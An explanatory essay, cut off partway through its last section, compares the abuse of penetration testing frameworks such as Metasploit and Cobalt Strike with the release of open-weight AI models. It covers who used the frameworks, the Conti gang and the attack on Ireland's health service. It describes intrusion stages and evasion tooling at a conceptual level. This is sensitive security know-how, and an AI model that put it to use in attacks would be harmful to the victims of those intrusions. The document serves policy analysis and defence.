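# What the abuse history of penetration testing frameworks predicts about open-weight AI models

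## What are penetration testing frameworks, and why compare them with open-weight models?

A penetration testing framework, or offensive framework, is a software package that combines tools for several stages of a computer attack so that defenders can rehearse one. The two best known are Metasploit, a free framework that dates from 2003, and Cobalt Strike, a commercial one from 2012. Criminals and state hacking groups adopted both. For more than twenty years, developers of these frameworks have faced a problem that AI developers now share. A capability that helps defenders also helps attackers, so whoever releases it has to decide who gets it and on what terms. The problem is most acute for open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

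### What a penetration tester does

A penetration tester attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The tester and client agree in advance on what the tester may attack, by what methods and when. NIST (2008), the US standards agency, calls these limits "rules of engagement" and supplies a template for them. The agency's guide to security testing gives its ordinary purposes as finding vulnerabilities and checking that a system complies with a policy (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2008). Practitioners tend to describe the aim in business terms. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions* describes the tester's job as identifying the business risk of an attack, not proving that they can "hack" the client.

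A red team does a broader version of the same job. The name comes from military exercises, where it meant the side that played the enemy. *Red Team Tools in the Hands of Cybercriminals and Nation States* (Hilt and Zahravi) dates the term's spread in computer security to the late 1990s and early 2000s, first among governments and militaries and later among private firms. A narrow penetration test looks for technical holes, while a red team may also deceive staff or try to get into the building, and it also tests whether the defenders notice. Red-team frameworks have to evade detection, a feature that otherwise looks sinister, because defenders learn very little from an exercise if every antivirus program catches the intruder.

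### The stages of an intrusion

Most intrusions, permitted or not, go through four stages: entry, implant, spread, and theft or extortion.

Entry means getting a first foothold. The intruder may use an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in software to make the software do what its owner did not intend, or may email an employee and persuade them to open a file or give up a password.

The intruder then installs an implant, a program that receives commands from outside, on the victim's machine. The operator controls the implant through a command-and-control server. Microsoft's *Looking for the Sliver lining* (2022) describes the usual arrangement, in which the server accepts connections from implants and operators send commands using a separate client application. Many frameworks also offer a "stager", a small program that mainly fetches the full implant. Using a stager keeps most of the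 malicious code out of the original email, so there is less for a filter to detect.

The first machine an intruder breaks into is rarely the one they want, so they spread through the network. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacker behaviour, divides this stage into several goals, including discovery (learning what is on the network), credential access (stealing account names and passwords), privilege escalation (gaining higher permissions) and lateral movement (getting from one machine to the next). Theft or extortion comes last. A spy copies data out of the network and tries to leave unnoticed, while an extortion gang usually encrypts the victim's machines and demands money, and may copy the data too.

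Frameworks help more with some of these stages than others. Metasploit began as a collection of exploits, so at first it helped mainly with entry. Cobalt Strike and most of its successors are "post-exploitation" frameworks, used mainly after an attacker has a foothold, and they make the implant and the spread much easier. According to MITRE's *Cobalt Strike* (2017), that product covers the full range of tactics in the catalogue within a single system. Frameworks help least with the last stage. They can carry files out of a network, but they don't pick a victim who can pay, negotiate a ransom or launder the proceeds.

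### From SATAN to AdaptixC2

The argument over releasing such tools is older than the frameworks. In the early 1990s, Farmer and Venema's *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into it* proposed that administrators look at their own systems as an intruder would. They turned the idea into a program, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN), and released it free on the internet on 5 April 1995. SATAN was a scanner, not yet a framework. It listed a network's known flaws and explained how to fix each one, without breaking in. Brown (1995) reported in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet* that all of the flaws were already public, but the information was hard to find and collate, and in practice only dedicated administrators knew where to look.

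The release still drew fierce criticism. One trade newspaper compared it to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes", and Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics over it. *Satan Software Hits Computer Net*, an Associated Press report in The Spokesman-Review, described a disagreement that has hardly changed since. Donn Parker, a security consultant at SRI International, thought Farmer should have sold the program only to experts who guard computer systems. Farmer expected abuse to fall because people would make better decisions about their own security.

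Metasploit grew out of a more practical frustration. In *Metasploit and Money*, HD Moore (2010) recalls working in 2003 for a small consulting firm whose testers depended on open-source and half-underground tools. The exploits in circulation were often useless for professional work because each targeted one particular configuration and lacked the information another tester would need to adapt it. Moore's managers had no time for a development project, so he started one himself, at first as a game in which the target network was the map and the exploits were the weapons. The project became a common structure that let a tester choose an exploit, separately choose the code to run once the exploit worked, and combine the two.

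Moore announced the first version of Metasploit on a penetration testing mailing list in October 2003 (*MetaSploit Exploit Framework v1.0*). The list's footer advertised Core Impact, a commercial rival, with the question "Tired of using 300 different tools to do one job?" Version 1.0 had 11 exploits. The second version, released in April 2004, was labelled a "script kiddie tool", meaning a tool for novices who run other people's attack code without understanding it. Rapid7's *Metasploit Hits 1000 Exploits* (2012) counts 177 exploits in March 2007 and 1,000 in December 2012, when the collection was growing by about four a week. Outsiders wrote more than half of them. Rapid7, a security company, had bought the project in October 2009 and kept the framework free.

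Cobalt Strike grew out of Metasploit. According to Cobalt Strike's short biography of its creator, Raphael Mudge, he had been a penetration tester and a security researcher for the US Air Force, and in 2010 he wrote Armitage, a free graphical interface for Metasploit. The following year he taught a course in which students assembled a targeted email attack by hand. In a history of these courses on the Cobalt Strike site, he explains that he used the syllabus as the specification for a product that would automate the students' work. Cobalt Strike went on sale in 2012. Within a year Mudge had added Beacon, its implant, and version 3.0, released in September 2015, no longer needed Metasploit. He wrote that the method of attack version 3.0 supported was not specific to Cobalt Strike, and that the implant at the centre of it "can be anything" with suitable communication options.

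Plenty of developers have supplied one:

- PowerShell Empire had its premiere at BSidesLV, a Las Vegas security conference, in 2015. Its Windows implant ran on PowerShell, the scripting system that comes with Windows. According to SpecterOps, the security firm that hosts its page, the project absorbed a Python counterpart for Linux and Mac computers and retired in 2019.
- Sliver appeared as Empire was closing down. Bishop Fox's *A How-To Guide for Using Sliver* describes it as an open-source alternative to Cobalt Strike and says that two of the security firm's researchers introduced it at a conference in June 2019. Microsoft dates the public release to late 2019.
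- Brute Ratel, a commercial product by the Indian researcher Chetan Nayak, followed in December 2020. MITRE's *Brute Ratel C4* (2023) notes that he designed it specifically to avoid antivirus programs and "endpoint detection and response", software that watches individual machines for suspicious behaviour.
- Havoc is the work of Paul Ungur, who put it on the code-sharing site GitHub in October 2022, as MITRE's *Havoc* (2025) records.
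- AdaptixC2 is the most recent of the group. A developer who uses the name RalfHacker made it public in August 2024, according to LinuxInsider. By early May 2025 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, was finding it on victims' machines.

### Free code and licensed products

Farmer and Parker's 1995 disagreement became a choice between two ways of releasing a tool. Metasploit, Sliver and Havoc are open source, so anyone can download, read and change the code. The developers keep no list of users and cannot recall copies. Open release also helps defenders, who can study the code and write detection rules for it. Microsoft says open-source frameworks attract attackers because they are low-cost, easy to modify and make attribution difficult.

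Cobalt Strike, Brute Ratel and Core Impact are sold under licence, so their sellers can vet buyers, meaning check who they are, before giving them access. According to The Hacker News (2022), a Brute Ratel licence in July 2022 cost $2,500 per user for the first year and $2,250 to renew, and Nayak had sold more than 480 licences to 350 customers. Sellers also keep some control after the sale. According to SANS, a security training organisation, Nayak can revoke the licences of malicious customers. Sellers can also put a watermark in each copy, a mark meant to show where the copy came from. All of these measures depend on the software remaining as the seller supplied it, and a cracked copy has been altered to run without a valid licence.

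Open-source code also has a licence, but "licensed" here means sold under the vendor's control. Metasploit has had several licences. Moore tightened the terms for version 3.0 after another company sold a product with an almost identical list of exploits and contributed nothing back, then loosened them in 2008 to attract developers. Neither change was a response to attackers. An open-source licence governs copying by people who respect licences, and it does not stop someone who is already breaking into computers.

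### Open-weight models, closed models and staged access

AI developers face a similar choice. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. If the developer publishes them, the model is called open-weight. Users can run it on their own or rented machines, where the developer can't see what they do, and can train it further for purposes the developer never intended. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can record requests, refuse some of them and close accounts.

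Staged access means that developers give the most capable models to vetted users first, and to others later, with limits, or never. In security, the usual hope is that defenders will find and fix flaws before attackers have help from equally capable models. How much time defenders have depends partly on how soon open-weight models catch up.

Publishing a model's weights resembles putting Sliver or Havoc on GitHub, and staged access resembles selling Cobalt Strike to approved customers. These parallels are not exact. A Cobalt Strike customer receives a working copy of the program, which can leak, while the user of a closed model receives only its answers. A framework is also a fixed set of techniques that a person operates, whereas a model can write new code and, as an agent, carry out some of the steps itself.

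### Three kinds of uplift

A tool's uplift is what a person can do with it beyond what they could do with the next best thing available. Uplift is more useful than a count of the attackers who use the tool, because the count does not measure how much the tool helps them. SATAN's list of flaws was already public, so the next best thing to running the program was to search scattered advisories by hand. Its uplift was large for someone who did not know where to look and close to zero for an administrator or intruder who had already read the advisories.

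Uplift therefore depends on who holds the tool, and it comes in three kinds.

Novice uplift means enabling an unskilled person to do something they couldn't do before. This was the main fear in 1995, when experts consulted by the Associated Press thought SATAN was significant because novices could use it. They imagined youngsters using it to play pranks and vandals using it to scramble a hospital's records.

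Competent-group uplift lets people who can already break into networks do more of it at lower cost. A criminal crew that could write its own implant with a programmer and a few months of work downloads one instead and spends that time attacking victims. Hilt and Zahravi argue that automated tools let criminals exploit known flaws on many systems before the owners can patch them. They also argue that public tools let states with small budgets run operations they previously couldn't afford.

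Expert uplift helps a highly skilled group avoid identification or save effort. A well-funded intelligence service can build its own implant, which may work better than a public one, but investigators who find that implant at two victims can link the intrusions. If they find the public framework Sliver instead, they have to consider everyone who uses it, including contracted penetration testers. Using Sliver also lets the service avoid exposing a secret tool on a target that a public one can handle.

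The three kinds of uplift would leave different traces. Novice uplift should show up as new attackers with no earlier record of serious intrusions. Competent-group uplift would mean roughly the same groups attacking more victims, and expert uplift would show mostly in cases that investigators struggle to attribute. One tool can provide all three at once, which makes the traces hard to separate.

They also respond to different controls. A price of $2,500 a year is an obstacle to a curious teenager but a small expense for a gang with ransom income. Vetting may turn away a buyer with no plausible employer, but an intelligence service can invent one. Detection rules that recognise a framework's default settings will catch people who leave those settings alone but miss experts, who change them.

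So the comparison with open-weight models depends on which kind of uplift the frameworks mainly provided and which controls changed it. If novices gained most, the strongest reason to withhold a model's weights would be to limit the number of capable attackers. If groups that could already attack gained most, the value of withholding weights would depend on how much more time and money those groups would need, and how easily they could switch to something else.

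## Who used the released frameworks: novices, organised criminals or states?

Novices, organised criminals and states all used the released frameworks. State hacking groups adopted them early and still use them. The most visible growth between 2019 and 2021 was among criminals, especially ransomware gangs, which encrypt a victim's files and demand money. Novices appear least often in reported cases, but they may be undercounted because their failed attacks leave little to investigate. Organised groups of middling skill probably gained most, because they could already break into networks and the frameworks let them do it more often and with less effort.

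### Public attack tools inside malware

Until 2020, people argued about the release of attack tools mostly from personal experience. Paul Litvak, a researcher at the Israeli security company Intezer, tried to supply data by studying free tools, from complete frameworks to small code libraries that do a single job. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives the total as 129 tools, while The Daily Swig (2020) describes 80 projects that he matched by their code and 29 script-based ones.

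The small libraries were hard to trace because attackers copy them into larger programs, and an investigator can identify the program without noticing the borrowed code. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, describes a tool that compiled dozens of these libraries into the different machine code patterns that the same source code can produce. He then searched for those patterns in Intezer's malware database, which held thousands of samples that security companies had already tied to particular groups, so a match connected a public library to a named attacker. For the script-based tools, he relied on existing reports.

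He found matches at every level of the business, from DarkHotel, a group that ZDNet places among the nation-state hackers, to the criminal operation TrickBot. Attackers most often adopted two kinds of tool:

- Memory injection libraries run code inside another program's memory, where antivirus software has more trouble finding it. ReflectiveDllInjection was the most popular, followed by MemoryModule.
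- Remote access tools give an operator control of a distant machine. Empire, PowerSploit and Quasar led this group.

Attackers overwhelmingly chose Mimikatz, a free program that extracts Windows passwords, to move between machines. They usually used UACME to get past the Windows prompt that asks a user to approve a change, although Asian groups seemed to prefer an older tool, Win7Elevate, probably because more computers in their region ran Windows 7.

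Attackers largely ignored two other kinds of tool. The first was dedicated password stealers (Litvak counted Mimikatz under movement between machines). He thought attackers passed these over because underground forums already offered better ones. Publishing these tools therefore gave attackers little uplift. The second was tools with complex features that took real understanding to use. Attackers rarely used these even when they were obviously powerful. Litvak concluded that researchers who publish attack tools should make them complicated on purpose. His data fit that advice but don't prove it, since many intrusions may not need the complicated features.

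The Daily Swig reports that Litvak sorted the attackers into three levels of skill. Groups at the lowest level copied and pasted code they barely understood and often forgot to remove incriminating text from it. The middle level was mostly criminals who understood the tools, customised them and built them into their own. The top level, which included many state-sponsored groups, used public tools more subtly. The Russian group Turla, for example, had used Metasploit for two years in the first step of its infections. If an infection failed, Turla could leave, and the defenders would find only traces of a program that anyone might have used.

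Litvak also told The Daily Swig that a government can pay for its own tools, whereas a criminal group has to "use their resources more efficiently" and so outsources the work to public projects. This suggests that the middle level, organised criminals, benefited most. However, his map shows only who used a tool, not how much worse they would have done without it.

### The groups in MITRE's catalogue

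MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour, ATT&CK, lists the named groups that public reports have connected with each tool, which allows a rough count by group. MITRE's *Mimikatz* (2017), last updated in May 2026, lists 52 groups. By the usual attributions, 37 of them work for states or carry out espionage and 15 are criminal. Y-Security's *S0363 Empire* (2019), which reproduces MITRE's entry for Empire, lists 17 groups. Ten are state-linked or espionage groups, six are criminal and one, LazyScripter, is hard to place.

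The references in MITRE's entry for Cobalt Strike point to more than two dozen groups. Glexia's *S0154*, a copy of the entry with added commentary, describes 12 of them, eight engaged in espionage and four in crime. Groups using Metasploit can't be counted this way because, as Vectra AI's *Metasploit explained* notes, it has no MITRE entry of its own.

| Tool | Named groups | State-linked or espionage | Criminal | Unclear |
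|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimikatz | 52 | 37 | 15 | 0 |
| Empire | 17 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Cobalt Strike | more than 24 | 8 of the 12 described | 4 of the 12 described | 0 of the 12 described |
| Metasploit | no entry | – | – | – |

Some groups fit both the criminal and state columns. The Chinese group APT41 spies for the state and also steals for profit, and North Korea's APT38 robs banks for its government. Both count here as state-linked.

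States appear to be the main users in these figures, by more than two to one for Mimikatz, but the catalogue counts named groups, not attacks. A spy agency that used Mimikatz against one ministry counts as much as a gang that used it against hundreds of companies. Analysts also put more effort into naming spies than criminals. Glexia's copy lists two ransomware intrusions with Cobalt Strike (C0015 and C0018) as campaigns, but nobody has identified the attackers, so they don't add to the number of groups.

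Ten of Empire's 17 groups are also on the Mimikatz list, among them Turla, the Iranian group MuddyWater and the ransomware gang Wizard Spider. These are established attackers who choose from several public tools, rather than newcomers whom one tool brought into the field. Some of them modify the tools they download. Threat Group-3390, a Chinese group, has its own modified Mimikatz called Wrapikatz, and MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities* records that the Iranian group APT39 has customised versions too.

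In 2018 the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States published a joint report highlighting five public hacking tools, including Empire. According to the report, even the most sophisticated groups use common public tools to reach their objectives. This practice has continued. Malpedia, an online encyclopedia of malware, lists two reports from October 2026 on an attacker called k0t that pair Mimikatz with AdaptixC2, one of the newest frameworks.

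### Cobalt Strike spreads through ordinary crime

Counting attacks gives a different result from counting groups. Proofpoint, an email security company, sees attacks at their start, when a malicious file or link reaches a customer by email. Its report *Cobalt Strike: Favorite Tool from APT to Crimeware* (2021) found that attackers' use of Cobalt Strike rose 161% from 2019 to 2020. Proofpoint attributed two-thirds of the campaigns it identified from 2016 through 2018 to well-resourced criminal organisations or to APT groups ("advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for skilled and usually state-backed intruders). From 2019 to mid-2021, it could attribute only 15% of campaigns to any known attacker.

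These figures don't quite show a move from states to criminals, though people often summarise them that way. The early two-thirds already included big criminal operators such as FIN7, which is known for stealing payment-card data. The later 15% covers everyone Proofpoint could name, and the other 85% might be newcomers or established gangs that left too little evidence to identify. Criminals made up the bulk of the campaigns Proofpoint could attribute in 2020, which is a better sign of the change. Sherrod DeGrippo, who ran Proofpoint's threat research, told TechRepublic in *How legitimate security tool Cobalt Strike is being used in cyberattacks* that financially motivated attackers were now "armed similarly to those financed and backed by various governments".

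The size of the rise is also hard to judge, because Proofpoint declined to give the numbers behind the 161%, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals are deploying legit security tools far more than before, researchers conclude* (2021). Proofpoint said that attackers had targeted tens of thousands of organisations with Cobalt Strike, but that figure counts organisations targeted rather than breached, and one gang with a long mailing list can add thousands to it.

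Proofpoint's individual cases make it easier to distinguish the kinds of uplift. TA547, a criminal group that the company had followed since 2017, mainly distributed programs that steal banking details, and in February 2021 it added Cobalt Strike as a later step in its attacks. In the same month TA800, another established group, began sending Cobalt Strike directly instead of first installing a separate loader. Both groups already knew how to get malware onto a victim's machine and adopted a better implant, which broadly fits competent-group uplift.

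Ransomware investigators saw Cobalt Strike later in the attack. Liebenberg and Huey report in *CTIR quarterly trends Q4 2020* that 66% of the ransomware cases Cisco's incident-response team handled that quarter involved the tool. Ransomware gangs had relied on mass-market trojans such as Emotet and TrickBot to prepare their attacks, and Liebenberg and Huey suggest that Cobalt Strike was replacing these trojans. In one case, at an engineering company, an infected machine contacted the attackers' Cobalt Strike server every six minutes. The attackers also used ordinary remote-desktop connections, the commercial support program TeamViewer and a free tool for testing large Windows networks before LockBit ransomware encrypted the files.

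The 66% covers one quarter and one company's clients, and Liebenberg and Huey don't say how many cases it represents. Cobalt Strike was also common by other measures. Sophos' *The Phantom Menace* reports that it made up about 20% of the attack tools that the company's products detected by signature (a known pattern in the code) in the first quarter of 2023. IT Services Hungary's *Cybercriminals are using security tools to facilitate attacks* cites a count by the intelligence firm Recorded Future, in which Cobalt Strike and Metasploit together accounted for more than a quarter of the malware command-and-control servers set up in a year. That count is one of the few figures that include Metasploit, but it doesn't show who was using the tools.

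One gang's method helps explain this popularity. The security firm Advanced Intelligence reconstructed an attack by a group using Ryuk ransomware and found 15 steps from the first infection to the encryption. SC Media's *What one threat group's work tells us* lists the tools. The gang used its own malware to get in and for the final encryption. In between, it mostly used tools that other people had written. It relied heavily on Cobalt Strike, for which a year's licence then cost $3,500. It also used Mimikatz and another free tool, LaZagne, to get passwords, and ordinary administrators' programs to explore the network.

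### How Conti made a framework into routine work

The gang behind Ryuk went on to run Conti, one of the largest ransomware businesses of 2020 to 2022. Conti's operations are unusually well documented because insiders leaked its files twice. In August 2021 an affiliate, a hacker who broke into networks for a share of the ransom, posted the group's training material on a Russian-language forum after complaining that he had received only $1,500. In February 2022 Conti declared support for the Russian government as the invasion of Ukraine began, and within days a leaker sympathetic to Ukraine published tens of thousands of the group's internal chat messages.

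The training material, mostly instructions in Russian, showed operators how to use Cobalt Strike, find administrators' accounts, and copy valuable files before encryption. Analysts at Cisco Talos, who translated the documents in 2021, thought them thorough enough for even an amateur to carry out a destructive attack. Whoever writes such a manual has to understand the whole intrusion, but an operator following it needs to understand much less and learn only one control panel.

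The leaked chat messages showed how Conti was organised. Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers computer crime, analysed them in his 2022 series *Conti Ransomware Group Diaries* and found that Conti had between 65 and more than 100 salaried employees at different times. Programmers wrote the malware, testers checked it against security products, administrators looked after the servers, and a team that Conti called penetration testers broke into networks. Many of the lower-ranking staff earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month. The security company Check Point analysed the same leak and described a personnel department that recruited partly through ordinary job sites. It also reported that some employees apparently didn't know at first that they were working for criminals.

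Cobalt Strike suited this arrangement, and Conti arranged a paid licence through an intermediary. The product lets several operators share one server, so a team can hand over a victim without starting again. With standard software and a standard manual, a manager can replace a worker who leaves. *Cobalt Strike, a Defender's Guide* (2021), by the DFIR Report, a group of volunteer analysts who publish detailed accounts of intrusions, gives ease of use and extensibility as the reasons attackers chose it. Both matter more to an employer with staff to train than to a lone expert. Conti might have used another tool in the same way, but it would still have needed one that new staff could learn quickly.

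Some evidence suggests that the manuals also worked outside the gang. In C0015, one of the two unattributed intrusions in Glexia's copy of the catalogue, the attackers made visible mistakes but still went from first infection to Conti ransomware in five days, using Cobalt Strike on the way. Researchers judged from the pattern of activity, including those mistakes, that the attackers had probably been following the widely circulated Conti manual.

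### The attack on Ireland's health service

Conti's best-documented victim is the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health system. The accounting firm PwC reconstructed the attack in an independent review that the HSE published in December 2021.

The attack began on 16 March 2021, when the attackers emailed an HSE employee a malicious Excel file. The employee opened it two days later, which gave the attackers access to one workstation. On 31 March the workstation's antivirus program detected both Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, but the HSE had set it to monitor and not to block, and nobody followed up the alert.

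The attackers reached the HSE's servers on 7 May and spread to several hospitals over the following days. They took over administrator accounts and copied data. On 13 May the HSE's antivirus supplier warned it by email of unhandled threats on at least 16 systems. Early the next morning, eight weeks after the employee had opened the file, the attackers set off the ransomware. The HSE shut down its computer systems nationwide. Hospitals cancelled appointments and staff went back to pen and paper. On 20 May Conti handed over a decryption key without payment, but still threatened to publish the stolen data. Even with the key, the HSE needed until September to recover all its servers.

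During the long middle stage of the attack, Cobalt Strike gave the attackers stable access to the first machine and a way to spread from it. Mimikatz is built to obtain the passwords that such a spread requires. The email and the ransomware came from elsewhere, and the attackers themselves judged that a health service might pay. PwC thought the techniques and software were relatively well known. It also found that the HSE had no single senior person responsible for cybersecurity.

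An attack that failed in the same week shows how much the outcome depended on the victim. On 13 May Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre learned of suspicious activity at the Department of Health, a separate organisation, and investigators found a suspected Cobalt Strike Beacon. Both networks had the same implant at the same time, but at the department somebody acted on the warning. When the attackers tried to run ransomware there the next morning, antivirus software and tools the investigators had installed stopped it.

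The HSE attack is therefore a good example of a framework helping a competent group, though it doesn't show that such tools are impossible to defend against. The attackers needed patience and enough staff to work through a large network for a week, but they didn't need a new technique or an implant that ordinary antivirus software would miss.

### What novices could and could not do

The claim that frameworks turn beginners into dangerous attackers dates back to SATAN. An SC Media article repeats it about Metasploit, saying the framework allows even novice criminals to "package and automate professional-grade attacks", but gives no example of a novice who did so. Research on beginners suggests that most used other tools.

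Britain's National Crime Agency interviewed young offenders and people on the fringes of computer crime for *Pathways into Cyber Crime* (2017). Many had started on gaming forums, looking for cheats. The agency singled out two kinds of tools, services that knock a website offline for a fee and remote access trojans, which let the user spy through somebody else's computer. Both came with step-by-step tutorials and cost little or nothing. Blackshades, one such trojan, sold for as little as $40. When US authorities announced arrests in 2014, they said thousands of people in more than 100 countries had bought it and infected over half a million computers.

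So novices did gain uplift, but much of it came from products that criminals made for them. Litvak likewise found that the underground market offered better password stealers. A teenager who wanted to watch a classmate through a webcam had no use for a framework that helps a team move through a corporate network.

Metasploit probably did help some beginners break in. It let a person who couldn't write an exploit choose one for a known flaw and run it against an unpatched machine. This gave the beginner a foothold on one computer. The tools in the 2018 joint report are used after a system has been compromised, as is Cobalt Strike for the most part, so many beginners would have failed before they could use much of what frameworks offer. To make money, a beginner with a foothold would still have had to gain control of the network without setting off alarms, and then manage the extortion without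 the framework's help.

Some low-skilled people did use the more advanced tools. Litvak's bottom level consisted of attackers who pasted in code they didn't understand. Sophos noted that cracked copies of Cobalt Strike were so widely available that only less experienced attackers were likely to pay for one, yet sellers were offering it as a service from $5,000. Inexperienced attackers with money were evidently plausible customers. Neither source shows how often such people succeeded.

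In MITRE's list of groups that used Mimikatz, LAPSUS$ comes closest to a successful novice group. It was a loose gang, including several teenagers, that broke into Microsoft, Nvidia and other large companies in 2021 and 2022. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, reported in 2023 that the group had relied mainly on cheap, well-known techniques. Its members tricked help desks, hijacked phone numbers to intercept login codes and paid insiders for access. They were young but very good at deceiving people, a skill that a framework doesn't supply. Mimikatz helped them once they were inside.

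Beginners could also join an organisation. In *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020), Ben Collier and colleagues at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre used interviews and forum posts to study the people who keep criminal services running. Much of the work was tedious maintenance and customer support that required little technical skill. Conti's lower-ranking staff were more like these workers than the lone hacker of popular imagination.

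### Did groups of middling skill gain most?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from security companies, which investigate attacks on clients who can afford to hire them, usually after serious damage. They don't investigate a novice who runs Metasploit against a patched server and gives up, or a state spy whom nobody discovers. Novices and states are therefore likely to be undercounted, and some of the apparent concentration of use among organised criminals must come from how the data are collected.

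The missing novice cases are mostly failures, and their absence matters less than it seems to because a tool that produces many failed attempts has not provided much uplift. If frameworks had regularly helped beginners collect ransoms, the victims would have called the same investigators as everyone else, and the reports would describe lone amateurs alongside the gangs. The best-documented reports mostly don't. A large novice effect is therefore unlikely, but it is not ruled out, because the 85% that Proofpoint left unattributed could include many newcomers.

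A new name is weak evidence of a new attacker. Storm-0501, one of the criminal groups on the Cobalt Strike list, has been active since 2021 and uses mainly commodity and open-source tools. According to Glexia's copy of the catalogue, it has worked with at least six kinds of ransomware, including Hive, BlackCat and LockBit. Counting ransomware brands would have made this one experienced group look like several new threats.

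States have a stronger claim than novices to having gained the most from the frameworks. They dominate MITRE's lists, and some of their gain is hard to see because public tools can hide who is attacking. Turla used Metasploit for this reason. But a state that loses access to a public tool can pay programmers to write another. Litvak's argument about resources implies that the saving matters most to a group that can use an implant but would find it expensive to build and maintain one. That describes criminal groups such as TA547 and the Ryuk gang, which used borrowed tools for the middle steps of its attacks. The sources support ranking organised criminals above states, but no study compares what each kind of attacker achieved with the frameworks against what it would have achieved without them.

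Conti is also hard to classify by skill, because the organisation was highly competent while many of the people in it were replaceable and some were close to beginners. Cobalt Strike helped them do things they couldn't have done alone, which is novice uplift by the usual definition, but they got it from an employer that also supplied the manual, the victims and the means of collecting a ransom.

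## Did publishing tools cause more attacks, or change which tool was used?

Publishing attack tools caused more attacks and also changed which tools attackers used. It probably made some attacks happen earlier and reach more victims, but many attackers who used a published tool would otherwise have used another one. Studies of exploit code roughly estimate the first effect. Nobody has measured either effect for complete frameworks, so the evidence for them is indirect, including what happened after the developers of PowerShell Empire abandoned it in 2019.

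### What a count of attacks leaves out

The harm from releasing a tool is the difference between the number of attacks that happened and the number the same people would have carried out if the developer had kept the tool private. Nobody can observe the second number, and counting the attacks that used the tool gives only part of the first.

Counting the break-ins that used a new framework can overstate or understate the harm caused by its release. Suppose, as an invented example, that investigators find 100 such break-ins. If 70 would have happened anyway with a different tool, the release accounts for 30. If penetration testers also used the framework to close holes that would have let in 10 other intruders, the net increase is 20. The count can also miss some of the harm, because a gang that saves six months of programming by using the framework may spend that time attacking more victims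 with other tools.

*Utilitarian Nightmare* (Caudill, 2020) turns the comparison into questions for researchers deciding whether to publish. The first is whether an attacker of average skill could exploit the flaw without the tool. Others concern defenders, including whether users have had time to install a patch and whether they could tell they are exposed without the tool. These questions can be hard to answer even after publication. Caudill was still unsure whether he had been right to publish flaws in a piece of ransomware's encryption, which could help victims recover their files but also showed its developer what to fix.

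### The practitioners' dispute

The dispute intensified in late 2019, after Andrew Thompson of the incident-response firm Mandiant wrote a blog post against releasing attack tools on the public internet without restriction. He thought the tools were useful to defenders but objected to how researchers distributed them.

Richard Bejtlich, a former chief security officer of Mandiant, supported him in *Security community tools help intruders*. He argued that intruders once had to pay to develop their own tools, but penetration testers and researchers now bear that cost. Top-tier groups are few and don't attack everyone, but once a researcher publishes a tool with the same capabilities, any criminal can use it against anyone. Public tools also make it harder to identify an intruder.

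Researchers often reply that they are only recreating what the top groups already have. Bejtlich thought this was out of date, because public researchers had caught up with or passed most of those groups. He conceded that when a top group uses a public tool, nobody can tell whether it set aside a tool of its own or never had one.

The blog post *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, a rebuttal to Thompson, argues that free tools let organisations find their own weaknesses before an intruder does, and that restricting them would hurt the organisations least able to pay. It also argues that popular tools are easy to detect, so an attacker who downloads one saves development time but is more likely to be caught unless they put some work into changing it.

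Mimikatz is the best example of a published attack tool that led to better defences. *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* (scriptjunkie, 2019) credits it with prompting Microsoft to protect the Windows processes that hold passwords, and eventually to build Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets from the rest of the system. Such defences work against a whole class of attacks, including those that use private tools. They also protect people who have never heard of Mimikatz, but only on machines where the feature is switched on. Dozens of named groups have still used Mimikatz.

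*Misconceptions* also cites the Shadow Brokers, who stole attack tools from the US National Security Agency and published them. The post says the leak led to fixes and let many organisations protect themselves before WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware worm. This example is weaker because WannaCry spread using one of the leaked exploits. It better supports another point in the post, that even a very well-funded and secretive group may fail to keep its tools private.

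In *Adding to the Dialogue*, a blogger who uses the name daniel-infosec says the most valid argument for releasing attack tools is that attackers would otherwise write their own. He accepts that criminals would do this, but argues that they would have to pay for the work, taking money and programmers from something else. He also doubts that many companies can use the detection rules that published tools make possible, because most can barely manage basic security. He bases this doubt on his own experience and that of his peers, and suggests a large survey to check it.

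The security researcher Amit Serper took the opposing view in an exchange with Bejtlich about Empire, reproduced in Daniel Miessler's newsletter. If state groups stop using Empire, Serper wrote, they will build their own unknown tools. A private implant costs its owner more, but defenders can't study its code before they encounter it. A company with a good monitoring team might therefore prefer to face Empire. A small firm without such a team would detect neither, so it would benefit if the extra expense meant fewer attacks.

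Miessler thinks a tool does good where the people exposed to it can learn from it. He cites a 2018 Gartner study of 3,160 organisations with a chief information officer, which found that 35% had no cybersecurity staff. So publishing tools disproportionately benefits organisations that already have security staff, except when it leads to improvements such as Credential Guard that a software maker can build in for everyone.

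The two sides also partly mean different things by recognising attackers. A company may use a signature for Empire to detect an intruder on its network without learning who the intruder is. Detection is also uncertain, because a company that sees an alert has to rule out its own testers first. All About Security's *Global median dwell time drops below one month* quotes a comment on Mandiant's annual findings that public tools let attackers blend in with security testing.

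Bejtlich proposed that researchers publish advice on detection and mitigation with each new tool. He saw no point in asking them to keep their work private, and he agreed that offensive tools are hard to separate from defensive ones.

### Measuring the effect of published exploits

Exploits are easier to study than frameworks because each one targets a particular flaw. Researchers can compare the exploit's publication date with the patch date, then count attacks on that flaw.

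Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first, commissioned a series of such studies from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. One of them, *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7*, covers almost 60,000 flaws added to the main public register from 2017 to 2020. Cyentia combined records of attacks from several sources, including the firewall maker Fortinet, with data on how nearly 500 organisations fixed their systems.

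When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier than when the patch came first. This gap widens over time, so its measured size depends on how long researchers track the attacks. The earlier *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6*, which followed a single year's flaws, put the gap at 47 days.

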